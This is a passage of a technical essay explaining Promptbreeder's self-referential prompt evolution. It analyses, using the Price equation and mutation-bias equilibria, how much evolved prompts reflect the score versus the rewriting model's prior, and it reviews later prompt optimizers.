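# What a self-referential prompt-evolution loop actually optimizes

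## How does Promptbreeder evolve both prompts and the instructions that rewrite them?

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model do a task better. The wording of an instruction can greatly affect performance. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried several instructions on Google's PaLM 2-L, using grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test. The model solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant nearly the same thing. Because such differences are hard to predict from the wording, researchers began to have language models write the instructions and to keep the ones that scored well.

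*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind program that keeps a population of prompts, has a language model rewrite them, and copies the ones that score well. The program also has the model rewrite the instructions it follows when rewriting prompts.

Promptbreeder selects prompts by the share of training questions that the model answers correctly, but this score may not be all that the loop optimizes. Selection can only act on texts that a language model has proposed, and that model favors certain phrasings whatever the task. Over many rewrites, this bias, called the mutator's prior, could determine where the population ends up. Promptbreeder also includes devices that keep the population varied, so a run may partly be a search for prompts that differ from one another, whether or not they are useful. A prompt that finishes with a high score could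 owe its wording to the score, the model's bias or the push for variety, and we can't tell which by reading the prompt.

### The parts and the two formulas

A task prompt, P, is the instruction that goes before a question to make a language model answer it better. A mutation prompt, M, tells a language model how to rewrite a task prompt; "Make a variant of the prompt." is a simple one. The model that does the rewriting is the mutator. To get a new task prompt, the program joins the mutation prompt and the old task prompt into one string and lets the mutator continue it:

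P′ = LLM(M + P)

The plus sign means only that one text follows the other. The same operation one level up gives a new mutation prompt:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is the hyper-mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting mutation prompts. The designers wrote it by hand ("Please summarize and improve the following instruction:"), and it never changes.

The same M and P yield a different P′ each time because the mutator samples its words at a high temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance. Neither formula includes the score, so the mutator's input doesn't show how well P has done so far, and the word "improve" in the hyper-mutation prompt has whatever meaning the model learned in training. The program uses the score to decide which texts to copy.

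Promptbreeder copies or discards each unit of evolution as a whole. A unit usually contains two task prompts and one mutation prompt. In the few-shot version, it also contains two or three solved examples, which the model sees before each question. The two task prompts follow Plan-and-Solve, an earlier hand-designed method with two stages. The model uses the first task prompt and the question to produce its working, then uses that working and the second task prompt to produce the answer. PaLM 2-L both rewrites the prompts and answers the questions, and the program grades the answers against an answer key.

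### Filling the population

A run starts from a problem description that the user writes. For GSM8K it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". To fill a population of 50 units from this one sentence, the program also uses two handwritten lists: 56 seed mutation prompts and 39 "thinking styles", which are general hints about problem solving. The mutation prompts range from serious ("How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?") to playful ("Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"). A typical thinking style is "How could I measure progress on this problem?"

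To create each initial task prompt, the program picks a thinking style and a mutation prompt at random, joins them to the problem description, and has the language model continue the text. The continuation becomes the task prompt. The program puts the marker "INSTRUCTION" before the description and "INSTRUCTION MUTANT" after it. Fernando and colleagues used a version of PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such a model only continues text, and the markers make a rewritten instruction the natural continuation.

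The resulting prompts vary. For GSM8K, one initial prompt was a request for a diagram of the problem, another was a request for an equation, and a third was "Do NOT use words to write your answer." Each unit starts the run with a mutation prompt from this draw.

So the starting material already reflects much human choice. In the conference version of *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2024) advise users to put as much knowledge of their field into the two lists as they can. They also show that a model can generate thinking styles from the problem description alone, by listing ideas and then listing more ideas under each one.

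### One generation

In each generation, the program randomly pairs the 50 units and holds a binary tournament in each pair, a scheme that Fernando and colleagues took from a 2011 paper by Inman Harvey. The program scores both units on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. The higher-scoring unit stays unchanged, and a mutated copy of it replaces the other. Each generation therefore requires 50 evaluations, and a typical run lasted 20 to 30 generations.

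This selection is strong but crude. Half of the population is replaced every generation, and a mutated copy may be far worse than its parent but isn't tested until the next round. The scores are also noisy. If a unit's true accuracy is 80%, its result on 100 random questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a rival with a true accuracy of 76% will still win about one tournament in four. Fernando and colleagues considered using a small fixed set of questions, which would have reduced this noise, but decided against it because the prompts might then have suited only those questions.

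The researchers stopped a run when the training scores seemed to level off, then tested the best unit from the whole run on questions not used during it. Twenty generations took about 12 hours and used about 301 million input tokens (word fragments).

### One unit through a full cycle

The overview figure in the 2024 version shows a small scored example, simplified to one task prompt per unit. The program draws the thinking style "Let's think step by step" and the mutation prompt "Change this instruction to make it more fun", and joins them to the description "Solve this math word problem". From this text, the mutator generates "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever". That sentence becomes the unit's task prompt, and the unit also keeps the mutation prompt. The unit scores 0.2, or 20 right answers in 100.

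Suppose the program now randomly pairs the unit whose prompt is about looking clever with another unit from the figure, which has the task prompt "Let's think step through this maths problem" and a score of 0.1. The unit with the prompt about looking clever wins. Two other units in the figure score 0.4 and 0.9, but they don't affect the result because a unit only has to beat the opponent it draws. The program then overwrites the loser, including its mutation prompt, with a copy of the winner.

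Promptbreeder then mutates the copy. Under plain rewriting, the mutator receives the mutation prompt, "Change this instruction to make it more fun", followed by the task prompt about looking clever, and its output becomes the new task prompt. Hyper-mutation takes two calls. In the first, the mutator receives the hyper-mutation prompt followed by the same mutation prompt, and returns a new mutation prompt, M′. In the second, it receives M′ followed by the task prompt, and returns a new task prompt, P′.

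The copy carries the new task prompt P′ and the new mutation prompt M′ into the next generation, where Promptbreeder scores P′ on 100 fresh questions. It never scores mutation prompts directly, so M′ survives as long as the task prompts paired with it keep outscoring their competitors.

### The mutation operators

Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in five classes, and the program picks one uniformly at random each time it mutates a copy. But their text describes ten procedures, and the two in the last class have their own probabilities.

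Direct mutation writes a new task prompt from one parent or from none. First-order prompt generation joins a mutation prompt M to a parent task prompt P and gives both to the LLM, which writes the new task prompt, P′ = LLM(M + P). Zero-order prompt generation ignores the existing prompts. The LLM receives only the problem description and "A list of 100 hints:", and the first hint it writes becomes the new task prompt. This can bring the population back to the task if its prompts have drifted away from it.

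Estimation-of-distribution mutation gives the mutator a list of prompts. The basic operator lists the population's task prompts in random order, without near-duplicates, for the mutator to continue. The rank-and-index operator lists them from worst to best but deliberately mislabels the order as descending, which made the output more varied. Lineage-based mutation lists any of the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population, oldest first, under a heading that describes the order as ascending in quality. Fernando and colleagues left numerical scores out of the population lists because, in early trials, the model could not interpret them and merely copied entries.

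Hyper-mutation changes the mutation prompt. The first-order operator gives the LLM a hyper-mutation prompt H and the current mutation prompt M to produce a new one, M′ = LLM(H + M). The zero-order operator generates a new mutation prompt from the problem description and a random thinking style, without using H or M. In both cases, Promptbreeder immediately uses the new mutation prompt to rewrite the unit's task prompt, so the unit's next score reflects the effect of the change.

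Lamarckian mutation is named after the biologist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The mutator's input includes a worked solution that led to a correct answer, describes it as the work of a friend who followed an instruction, and ends with "The instruction was:". The instruction the mutator generates to complete the text becomes the new task prompt.

The last class of operators recombines existing material. After another operator runs, prompt crossover has a 10% chance of replacing a task prompt with one from elsewhere in the population, favoring those with high scores. Crossover never applies to mutation prompts. Context shuffling replaces old worked examples with newer correct ones and occasionally resamples the whole set.

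Excluding that last class, only four of the eight operators use the unit's mutation prompt: first-order prompt generation, the rank-and-index operator and the two kinds of hyper-mutation. The other four use fixed wording from the designers. A unit with a useless mutation prompt can therefore still have good descendants, so a mutation prompt's survival depends less on its quality.

### What refers to itself and what stays fixed

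Promptbreeder is self-referential in that text the model has written governs how it writes the next text. The model follows mutation prompts to rewrite task prompts, and it rewrites the mutation prompts too. The Lamarckian operator adds a second route, since a task prompt shapes the model's workings and the operator can turn a working into a new task prompt. The mutator's temperature also evolves, changing by a random step of up to 0.2 with each copy.

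Promptbreeder does not change the model's weights, the problem description, the thinking styles, the set of operators, the two-stage order of prompting or the hyper-mutation prompt. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, call the self-reference "bounded" because the top-level instruction is hand-written. Zero-order hyper-mutation bypasses the hyper-mutation prompt but relies on the hand-written thinking styles, so the self-reference is still bounded.

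The scoring also stays fixed, which matters most for what the loop optimizes. Fernando and colleagues point out that their program produces new ways of generating variants but no new ways of evaluating them, and that "only the externally specified fitness function is used throughout". No mutation prompt can change what counts as a right answer, so the loop cannot rewrite its stated goal. It can still fail to serve that goal, because the score may have shaped only part of the final text.

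### Where the design came from

The idea of a system that improves its own way of improving is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber observed in 1990 that the program of a neural network is its weight matrix, and in 1993 he described a network that could modify its own weights, including those that controlled the modification. Such designs need extra parameters to control all the others, and a large model would need many of them. Fernando and colleagues applied the idea to text instead of weights. If a prompt is a kind of program for a language model, the model can rewrite its program in English without any training.

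Yongchao Zhou and colleagues introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier method for automated prompt search, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). APE has a model guess an instruction from examples of inputs and outputs, and can then generate variants of the best guesses over several rounds. On six tasks, the extra rounds helped marginally where a single round had fallen short of human-written prompts, and made hardly any difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found that quality stabilized after about three rounds. Fernando and colleagues linked this to a loss of diversity and offered Promptbreeder as the remedy.

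Two other systems from about the same time as Promptbreeder kept their rewriting instructions fixed. OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, gives the optimizing model a single meta-prompt that lists earlier prompts with their accuracies, lowest first, and instructs it to write a better one. Promptbreeder's mutator does not receive scores. EvoPrompt, by Qingyan Guo and colleagues, evolves a population as Promptbreeder does, but it starts from prompts that people wrote for the task and uses set instructions for mutation and crossover. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025), a later paper on evolutionary prompt search, accordingly treats hyper-mutation as Promptbreeder's key innovation.

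Promptbreeder dates from 2023 and ran on PaLM 2-L, with a few GPT-3.5 runs added in 2024. Its scores, such as 83.9% on GSM8K, are now mainly of historical interest, and the prompt wordings that suited those models may not suit current ones.

The idea of evolving the rewriting instructions has lasted better, though later designs tend to give the model evidence of what has worked, which Promptbreeder's formula M′ = LLM(H + M) does not include. In *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025), a model revises the prompts that guide its changes to algorithms, using a record of how the resulting algorithms performed. In *One Prompt Does Not Fit All* (2026), a model rewrites its editing instructions once it has collected enough successful edits to review.

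In SePO, Tao and colleagues evolve the rewriter's own prompt during the first stage of training. They score it by whether the prompts the rewriter produces with it raise accuracy on a pool of tasks, and they add a new version to the archive only if it improves on its parent. The rewriter therefore revises its own prompt, but the scoring function still comes from outside. Across five benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rewriting, the resulting prompts averaged 76.38%, against 71.89% for a hand-written instruction to think step by step.

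## How can one tell what such a loop is pursuing?

In both Promptbreeder and SePO, people write the scoring rule and the program can't change it, so the score is one natural meaning of the loop's "objective". The word can also mean the properties that help a unit to leave copies, or the kind of prompt that fills the population at the end, and these three may differ.

### Three senses of "objective"

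In Promptbreeder's runs on GSM8K, the designers wrote down accuracy on math problems. That is the stated score.

Selection can reward more than true accuracy. A unit only has to win its tournament, so an easy draw of questions or a weak opponent can also help it. If a grading program can only read answers in a certain format, selection favors prompts that produce that format. Promptbreeder copies whole units, so a mutation prompt can spread because the task prompts in its unit perform well.

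Fernando and colleagues report two task prompts that Promptbreeder evolved for GSM8K. One is the single word "SOLUTION", and the other is a numbered list that asks for neat working, full sentences and examples. The stated score was the same for both, so it can't by itself explain why one is terse and the other long-winded.

The program doesn't have to represent the end result anywhere. For example, a population may fill up with polite prompts even though no code, instruction or score refers to politeness, because the mutator tends to write politely and the score neither rewards nor penalizes it. Reading the program would not reveal this "objective", because it exists only as a pattern in the output.

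The mutator also has its own standard of improvement. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) contrasts classical genetic algorithms, which alter symbols without regard to their meaning, with systems like Promptbreeder, in which a language model rewrites a candidate to improve it. Promptbreeder's mutator works without numerical scores, so it relies on a standard the model learned in training, which may disagree with the stated score. Population genetics offers a way to measure how much each standard contributes.

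### Splitting one generation into selection and rewriting

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in any measurable trait into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to differences between parents and offspring:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as the number of words in a prompt. A prompt's fitness, w, is the number of prompts in the next generation that descend from it, counting the prompt itself if it survives unchanged. The average fitness is w̄. Δz is the difference between a prompt's trait and the average trait of its descendants. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when prompts with more of the trait leave more descendants. E is the average over all parents.

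The covariance term is selection. The other term, transmission bias, is the average difference between copies and their parents, weighted by the parents' success. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out of the formula.

A loop might start with four prompts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, with a mean of 25. The loop compares them in pairs, and the longer prompt always wins. The mutator shortens a copy of the winner by 30%, and this copy replaces the loser.

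| Prompt | Opponent | Descendants (w) | Their lengths | Average change (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 30 words | 0 | none | none |
| 20 words | 40 words | 0 | none | none |
| 30 words | 10 words | 2 | 30 and 21 | −4.5 |
| 40 words | 20 words | 2 | 40 and 28 | −6 |

Average fitness is 1. The covariance is the mean of w × z minus the product of the two means, or (60 + 80)/4 − 25 = 10, so selection adds 10 words. Transmission contributes (2 × −4.5 + 2 × −6)/4 = −5.25 words. The mean rises by 4.75 words, to 29.75.

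An observer who saw only the mean length would miss much of this. If the mutator cut each copy by four-sevenths, the two terms would cancel and the mean would stay at 25 words. Longer prompts would still win every tournament, the mutator would still shorten every copy, and nothing in the program would specify that length.

Now suppose that length doesn't affect the score and the winners are random. The expected selection term is zero, but the mutator still shortens the prompts, so the expected mean length falls by 3.75 words, to 21.25. Shrinking prompts therefore don't show that the score favors brevity.

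A single generation can also mislead by chance. If winners are random, the two tournaments have four equally likely results, with mean lengths of 12.75, 21.25, 21.25 and 29.75 words. One of these four results is the same as that of consistent selection for length. Gardner separates selection from chance by using a parent's expected fitness instead of its actual number of descendants. In practice, this means averaging over many generations or repeated runs.

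Gardner also stresses that the equation is an identity, so it holds for any population and cannot be used to predict anything without further assumptions. The covariance does not establish a cause either. Longer prompts may do better because they happen to contain a useful sentence, in which case adding empty words would not help.

The equation also applies outside genetics. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to changes in language, and *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies it to knowledge that many people edit. Editors who keep altering a text in the same direction can change it without any selection among versions, much as a mutator can.

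In Promptbreeder, the transmission term reflects more than the mutator's tendencies. Crossover and the Lamarckian operator both let success on the task influence how a copy differs from its parent, and the equation counts that influence as transmission. Computing the term separately for each operator would show how much these two contribute.

Selection also needs variation. The covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait times the variance of the trait. In the worked example, the slope is 0.08 descendants per word and the variance is 125, which gives the 10 words. If every prompt had the same length, selection could not change the length, however much length affected the score. Maintaining diversity can therefore strengthen selection without changing what it favors, but a method that does so by giving extra copies to unusual prompts also changes fitness.

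The trait can also be the score itself, in which case the transmission term shows whether rewriting improves or damages prompts on average. This effect matters a great deal over a long search. Brandenberger and colleagues analyze a simple model in which mutation multiplies a candidate's value by a constant and adds random noise. If mutation and recombination both tend to shrink values, the best value after n operations grows only about as fast as the square root of log n. If either operation preserves its parents' value on average, growth can be linear, and if either amplifies it, growth can be exponential. In the exponential case, much of the progress comes from the operator that produces the variants.

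### The balance over a long run

The Price equation covers one generation at a time. A result from population genetics describes where the process settles, provided that mutation is rare and reversible:

frequency of x ∝ prior(x) × exp(ν · score(x))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Prior(x) is how often text x would appear in the long run if the mutator kept rewriting texts without selection, and ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how strongly a difference in score affects copying. At ν = 0, the prior alone determines how often each text appears, and as ν grows, the highest-scoring texts come to dominate.

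Yoh Iwasa worked out a version of this balance in 1988. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that a family of evolutionary models is exactly analogous to thermodynamics, with selection opposing random drift as energy opposes entropy. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, wrote the result in the form used here, the distribution without selection multiplied by an exponential of fitness. Biologists need the prior too, because mutation favors some genetic sequences over others. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* multiplies Sella and Hirsh's distribution by a factor for that bias.

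The derivation is short. If mutation is rare enough, nearly the whole population carries one text, x. Now and then the mutator writes a new text, y, which either dies out or takes over before another appears. Reversibility, or detailed balance, means that without selection the traffic between any two texts is equal in both directions:

prior(x) × P(x → y) = prior(y) × P(y → x)

Selection then determines which new texts replace existing ones. In these models, the probability that y replaces x, divided by the probability that x replaces y, is exp(ν · [score(y) − score(x)]). Multiplying each text's prior by exp(ν · score) gives the settled distribution, because x is then replaced by y as often as y is replaced by x.

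For tournaments like Promptbreeder's, ν can be estimated. When accuracy is near 80%, a prompt that is truly one percentage point better wins about 57% of contests on 100 questions, which is odds of 1.33 to 1. To take over a population of N units, a prompt must win many such contests. The better prompt's chance of replacing the worse one throughout the population, divided by the chance of the reverse, is those odds raised to the power N − 1. With 50 units, that ratio is about a million to one, so ν is roughly 1,400 if scores run from 0 to 1. More units or more questions per contest would raise it.

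The same distribution is also the one that maximizes

expected score − (1/ν) × divergence from the prior

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(frequency(x)/prior(x)) over the population. It is zero if the population matches the mutator's unselected output, and it grows as the population concentrates on texts that the mutator rarely writes. The two statements agree because any candidate distribution's value on this measure is lower than the settled distribution's by 1/ν times the divergence between the two, which is never negative. The maximum is 1/ν times the logarithm of the sum that normalizes the frequencies. Geneticists call that logarithm "free fitness" (Kinney, 2026, *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*).

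A loop that met these conditions would behave as if it were optimizing a compromise between the score and the mutator's tendencies, even though nobody had specified that compromise.

Suppose the mutator produces one form of a prompt four times as often as its rival, but the rival scores higher. The rival overtakes the common form only when exp(ν · score difference) exceeds 4, which means that ν times the difference must exceed about 1.39. This requires a score advantage of about 7 percentage points at ν = 20, but only a tenth of a point at ν = 1,400.

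The prior can still matter in Promptbreeder, because four to one is a mild preference. A mutator's preference for an ordinary sentence over an odd one could easily be a million to one, and then even at ν = 1,400 the odd sentence needs to be a full point better to make up for that. The estimate of 1,400 also assumes that mutation is rare, which it isn't in Promptbreeder.

### Where language models depart from the theory

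Promptbreeder mutates every copy it makes, so an exact text spreads only if the mutator happens to reproduce it. But a family of related prompts can spread, and so can a feature that survives rewriting. If the mutator often removes a feature, the effective ν for that feature will be far below 1,400.

The runs are also short. With half the population replaced each generation, a typical prompt goes through only about 10 to 15 rounds of mutation in a run. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row without selection. In most chains, new programs became scarce only after 50 to 100 rewrites. If prompts behave similarly, a Promptbreeder population may still be strongly influenced by its starting texts when the run stops.

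Using new questions in each tournament adds noise to the scores, so the better prompt wins less reliably. This lowers ν but does not change the form of the equation. Noise is a bigger problem when researchers pick the best unit from the whole run, because a worse unit can get the highest score by luck.

The prior isn't constant either. Promptbreeder changes its mutation prompts during a run, and some operators give the mutator a list of the current population. The probability of moving from one task prompt to another therefore depends on more than the two texts. Treating a whole unit as x accounts for the mutation prompts, because each unit includes its own, but it doesn't account for the lists.

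The remaining issue is reversibility. Endless alternation between two texts, which Gurkan and colleagues often observed, is compatible with detailed balance because each rewrite has a matching reverse, but a cycle through three or more texts in a preferred direction violates it. One-way rewriting is also a problem, because a model that summarizes a detailed instruction will seldom restore the same details when it rewrites the summary.

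Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested directly for detailed balance in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. They gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, enough to count many transitions in both directions. Detailed balance implies that a loop through any three words is equally likely in either direction. Within sampling error, this held for the 140 triplets that the researchers could check.

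They then fitted a single number to each word, which acts as a negative log prior, and tested how well these numbers predicted the ratio of forward to backward transitions. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.92 for a system in which several models rewrote mathematical formulas to fit a dataset. Three smaller tasks with Qwen2.5-72B gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Guessing the next item in meaningless strings of integers gave lower correlations of 0.37 and 0.43. The fitting procedure creates some correlation by itself, so Song and colleagues also ran it on scrambled data and on simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly. For the GPT-5 Nano word task, the scrambled data gave 0.15 and the simulated data gave 0.90. The real result of 0.77 is much closer to the simulated one, but sampling does not explain the remaining difference.

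I would not lean too hard on the 0.92, though.

It covers only pairs of formulas with observed transitions in both directions. Of the 21,697 distinct transitions in that dataset, 18,935 had no observed reverse. Song and colleagues found these broadly compatible with detailed balance, but most occurred only once, so they are a weak test of one-way rewriting. None of the tasks involved rewriting prompts.

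The same data show how lopsided a prior can be. Starting from PERSONAL, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ATTITUDE in all 3,500 attempts. Starting from ATTITUDE, it wrote PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542 attempts, and nearly all the others were invalid. If detailed balance holds, the prior of ATTITUDE is about 114 times that of PERSONAL, and a score would have to outweigh this factor before PERSONAL could overtake ATTITUDE. In the formula task, the models tended to move toward forms they favored even when those forms did not fit the data better, so a strong preference isn't a sign of merit either.

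The formula is a reasonable guide to which influences matter and in which direction they act, but it doesn't reliably predict the final population of a real run. Intervening in the loop and observing the result is a better way to find that out.

### Four interventions

An experimenter can use the formula to choose what to vary, then change one thing at a time and check whether the endpoint moves. Changing the score alters the exponential factor, swapping the mutator alters the prior, and replacing the scores with random numbers sets ν to zero. The formula doesn't include diversity maintenance, so the experimenter has to remove it from the loop to find its effect.

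*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) sets a strict standard for holding everything else constant. The runs must share the same model, temperature, starting program, data, number of iterations and evaluation allowance, and a comparison that changes two factors at once does not count as causal evidence.

One test is to change the score, for example by rewarding correct answers to different questions or subtracting points for length. If the final prompts change accordingly, the score has shaped them. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because the same prompts may do well under both scores. In Promptbreeder, the problem description has to stay the same during this test, because the mutator reads it, even though a new task would normally come with a new description. An experimenter could also keep the same score but measure it more precisely. Using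 400 questions per tournament halves the noise and roughly doubles ν, which should move the population further from the mutator's unselected output if high-scoring prompts differ from those the mutator tends to produce.

One test is to **swap the mutator**, changing only the model that rewrites the prompts. If the model that answers the questions changed too, different prompts might score well. The rewriting instructions also matter. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) added one sentence to an optimizer's instructions, telling the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions, accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856. Promptbreeder evolves its rewriting instructions, called mutation prompts, so a clean swap would need a version with those prompts frozen alongside the ordinary one.

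An evaluation of the loop should examine the wording of the final prompts as well as their accuracy. Yang and Shi replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model on three tasks and found no clear gain in accuracy. The two models could still have written quite different prompts.

One test is to **remove diversity maintenance**. In Promptbreeder, that means dropping the filter that keeps texts with a similarity above 0.95 out of the lists the mutator sees, and labeling the ranked list correctly. A fall in accuracy would not prove that the loop seeks variety for its own sake, because selection needs variation to work on. The evidence would be stronger if the filter and the incorrect label kept varied prompts in the population in place of better ones.

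**Replacing the scores with random numbers** keeps the copying and rewriting but removes the connection to the task. Traits that appear just as strongly with random scores as with real ones don't need the score to explain them. This test differs from a neutral chain, in which the mutator repeatedly rewrites a single text, because tournaments still make some units ancestors of many others. In a population of 50 with random winners, about 40% of pairs share an ancestor from within the run after 25 generations. A population can therefore grow more uniform without any influence from the score or the mutator.

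The random numbers have to replace the scores everywhere. Promptbreeder also uses scores to order lists, choose prompts for crossover and record past winners, and its Lamarckian operator uses the answer key to pick correct solutions. Leaving any of these intact would let task information back in.

In one program-evolution loop, the score worked almost entirely by determining which programs the model saw, rather than by informing the model directly. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested a loop modeled on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, which shows the model earlier programs with their scores. Hiding the scores while still choosing the best programs lowered the result on a black-box optimization task only slightly, from 2.642 to 2.578. Showing the scores but choosing the programs at random lowered it to 1.429. The pattern was the same in all five domains.

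*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) reports a control closer to the random-number test. Its system evolves language model designs, and in the control run it selected designs at random, without experimental results. In runs of 500 and 1,000 designs, the full system achieved about twice the control's peak improvement. This shows that the score mattered for performance, but not which features of the designs came from the score and which from the model that wrote them.

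A high final score may also come from trying many texts and keeping the best, without any evolution. Yang and Shi tested this by making the model rewrite the original prompt or program every time instead of the best one so far. Over seven tasks, building on the best candidate gave accuracy on unseen examples that was 0.238 higher on average than always rewriting the original. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which evolves programs, also found that repeatedly rewriting the initial program did worst among the methods it tested for choosing which program to rewrite.

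Whichever intervention they use, researchers need to decide in advance which traits to compare, since two runs will almost never end with the same text. They also need several runs per condition to learn how much endpoints differ by chance; Yang and Shi used ten. They should then score the finalists again on new questions. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), skipping a final round of evaluation consistently lowered test performance because the search scores did not reliably identify the best candidate.

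Often more than one intervention changes the endpoint. Suppose that with one mutator the final prompts average 60 words under score A and 50 under score B, while with another mutator they average 30 and 20. Changing the score shifts length by 10 words and changing the mutator shifts it by 30, so the mutator has more influence on length within the range tested. The score might have more influence on accuracy. If the effect of the score depended on the mutator, there would be no single way to divide the influence between them.

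Such controls are still uncommon. Yang and Shi cite their own audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 had been compared, on an equal budget, with random search or with repeated rewriting of the starting point.

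## How closely do evolved prompts follow the stated score?

Much of the evidence fits the simplest view of a loop like Promptbreeder, that it optimizes the score its designers gave it. Prompts that score best on training questions often do better on new questions too, and in one experiment the search found good prompts for a task not mentioned in its problem description.

### Promptbreeder's results

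PaLM 2-L solved 83.9% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems with Promptbreeder's best prompt, "SOLUTION", and 80.2% with OPRO's best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". The gap of 3.7 points is about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real. Fernando and colleagues also tested PS+, a detailed hand-written Plan-and-Solve prompt, on the same model. Promptbreeder beat it on all eight reasoning datasets, by between 1.7 and 23.4 points.

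ETHOS is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to decide whether each one is hate speech. The hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scored 80%. Promptbreeder used the same sentence as its problem description and evolved two long prompts that together scored 89%. The evolved prompts define hate speech, list criteria for recognizing it and warn that satire may not count.

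These 2023 scores don't isolate the effect of selection. A model given the words "hate speech" and a request to elaborate will probably write definitions of hate speech even without selection by score.

### A task the description did not name

Fernando and colleagues therefore ran a more telling test, replacing the ETHOS description with "Solve the Problem". The handwritten mutation prompts and thinking styles don't mention hate speech either, so nothing in the starting material identified the task. Promptbreeder still reached 81.6%, slightly above the handwritten prompt that names the task and 7.4 points below the run with the full description.

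The prompts could pick up information about the task in two ways. A prompt that happened to make the model look for abuse would classify more comments correctly and so be copied more often. The Lamarckian operator was faster, because it has the mutator infer an instruction from correct solutions. Without that operator, the score fell to 64.6% on a yes-or-no task where random guessing gives 50%.

The researchers also removed three other components together: the varied starting prompts, the random choice of starting mutation prompts, and hyper-mutation. With the Lamarckian operator still in place, the score was 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised it to 70.4%, and restoring the random choice of mutation prompts raised it to 73.7%. The remaining 7.9 points needed to reach 81.6% would then come from the varied starting prompts.

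The small steps in this sequence may be due to chance. Fernando and colleagues report one score per version and don't say whether it is a training or test score. Even with 500 comments per version, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. The 17-point loss without the Lamarckian operator is much harder to explain by chance.

The loop recovered the task from scored examples, but much of the recovery seems to have depended on the mutator reading correct solutions, which counts as transmission rather than selection in the Price equation.

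### Optimizers from 2025 and 2026

Newer optimizers make more use of this second route. GEPA, an evolutionary optimizer from 2025, has a model read examples of failures before rewriting a prompt, and it keeps prompts that do best on at least some validation examples. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran GEPA with the open model Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.5%. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but by only 2 points on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

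Chen also built a control without evolution. A model writes prompts from randomly chosen examples, and the program scores each one on validation questions and keeps the best. With GPT-4.1 mini, this control matched GEPA's average of about 61% while using 55% fewer evaluations. The comparison used a single seed, and the averages hide differences between tasks, such as GEPA's 6-point lead on HotpotQA. Still, the result suggests that writing candidates and keeping the best accounts for much of what these optimizers achieve, which supports the view that the score matters more than the evolutionary procedure.

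*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) also weakens the case for the score. In its optimizer, one model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the losing prompt. The optimizer averaged 87.5% on nine hard reasoning tasks, the highest of the methods tested, though GEPA came first on two. When the researchers withheld the correct answers from the training examples, accuracy stayed close to its earlier level on six tasks, so the judging model's own idea of a good answer was nearly as useful on those tasks as the answer key.

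Stronger models may also leave less for a prompt to improve. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried GEPA with qwen3.8-flash on a financial-analysis task, and the score rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the day's noise. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA tried 28 rounds of rewriting and accepted none of the results. With gpt-6, however, the financial-analysis score rose by 0.14 according to their summary, or by 0.19 according to the two scores they report. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to reconstructed grading rules in the prompt. Most of their tests could easily miss a modest gain because they used only 20 held-out examples. They conclude that rewriting can fix errors of format or procedure but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

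### What 100 questions can distinguish

Part of the unevenness comes from the measurements that selection relies on. If a prompt's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/100)

which is 4 percentage points at p = 0.8. If the two prompts in a tournament answer independent batches, the variances add, so for true accuracies of 82% and 80% the measured difference has a standard error of

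√((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)/100) ≈ 0.055

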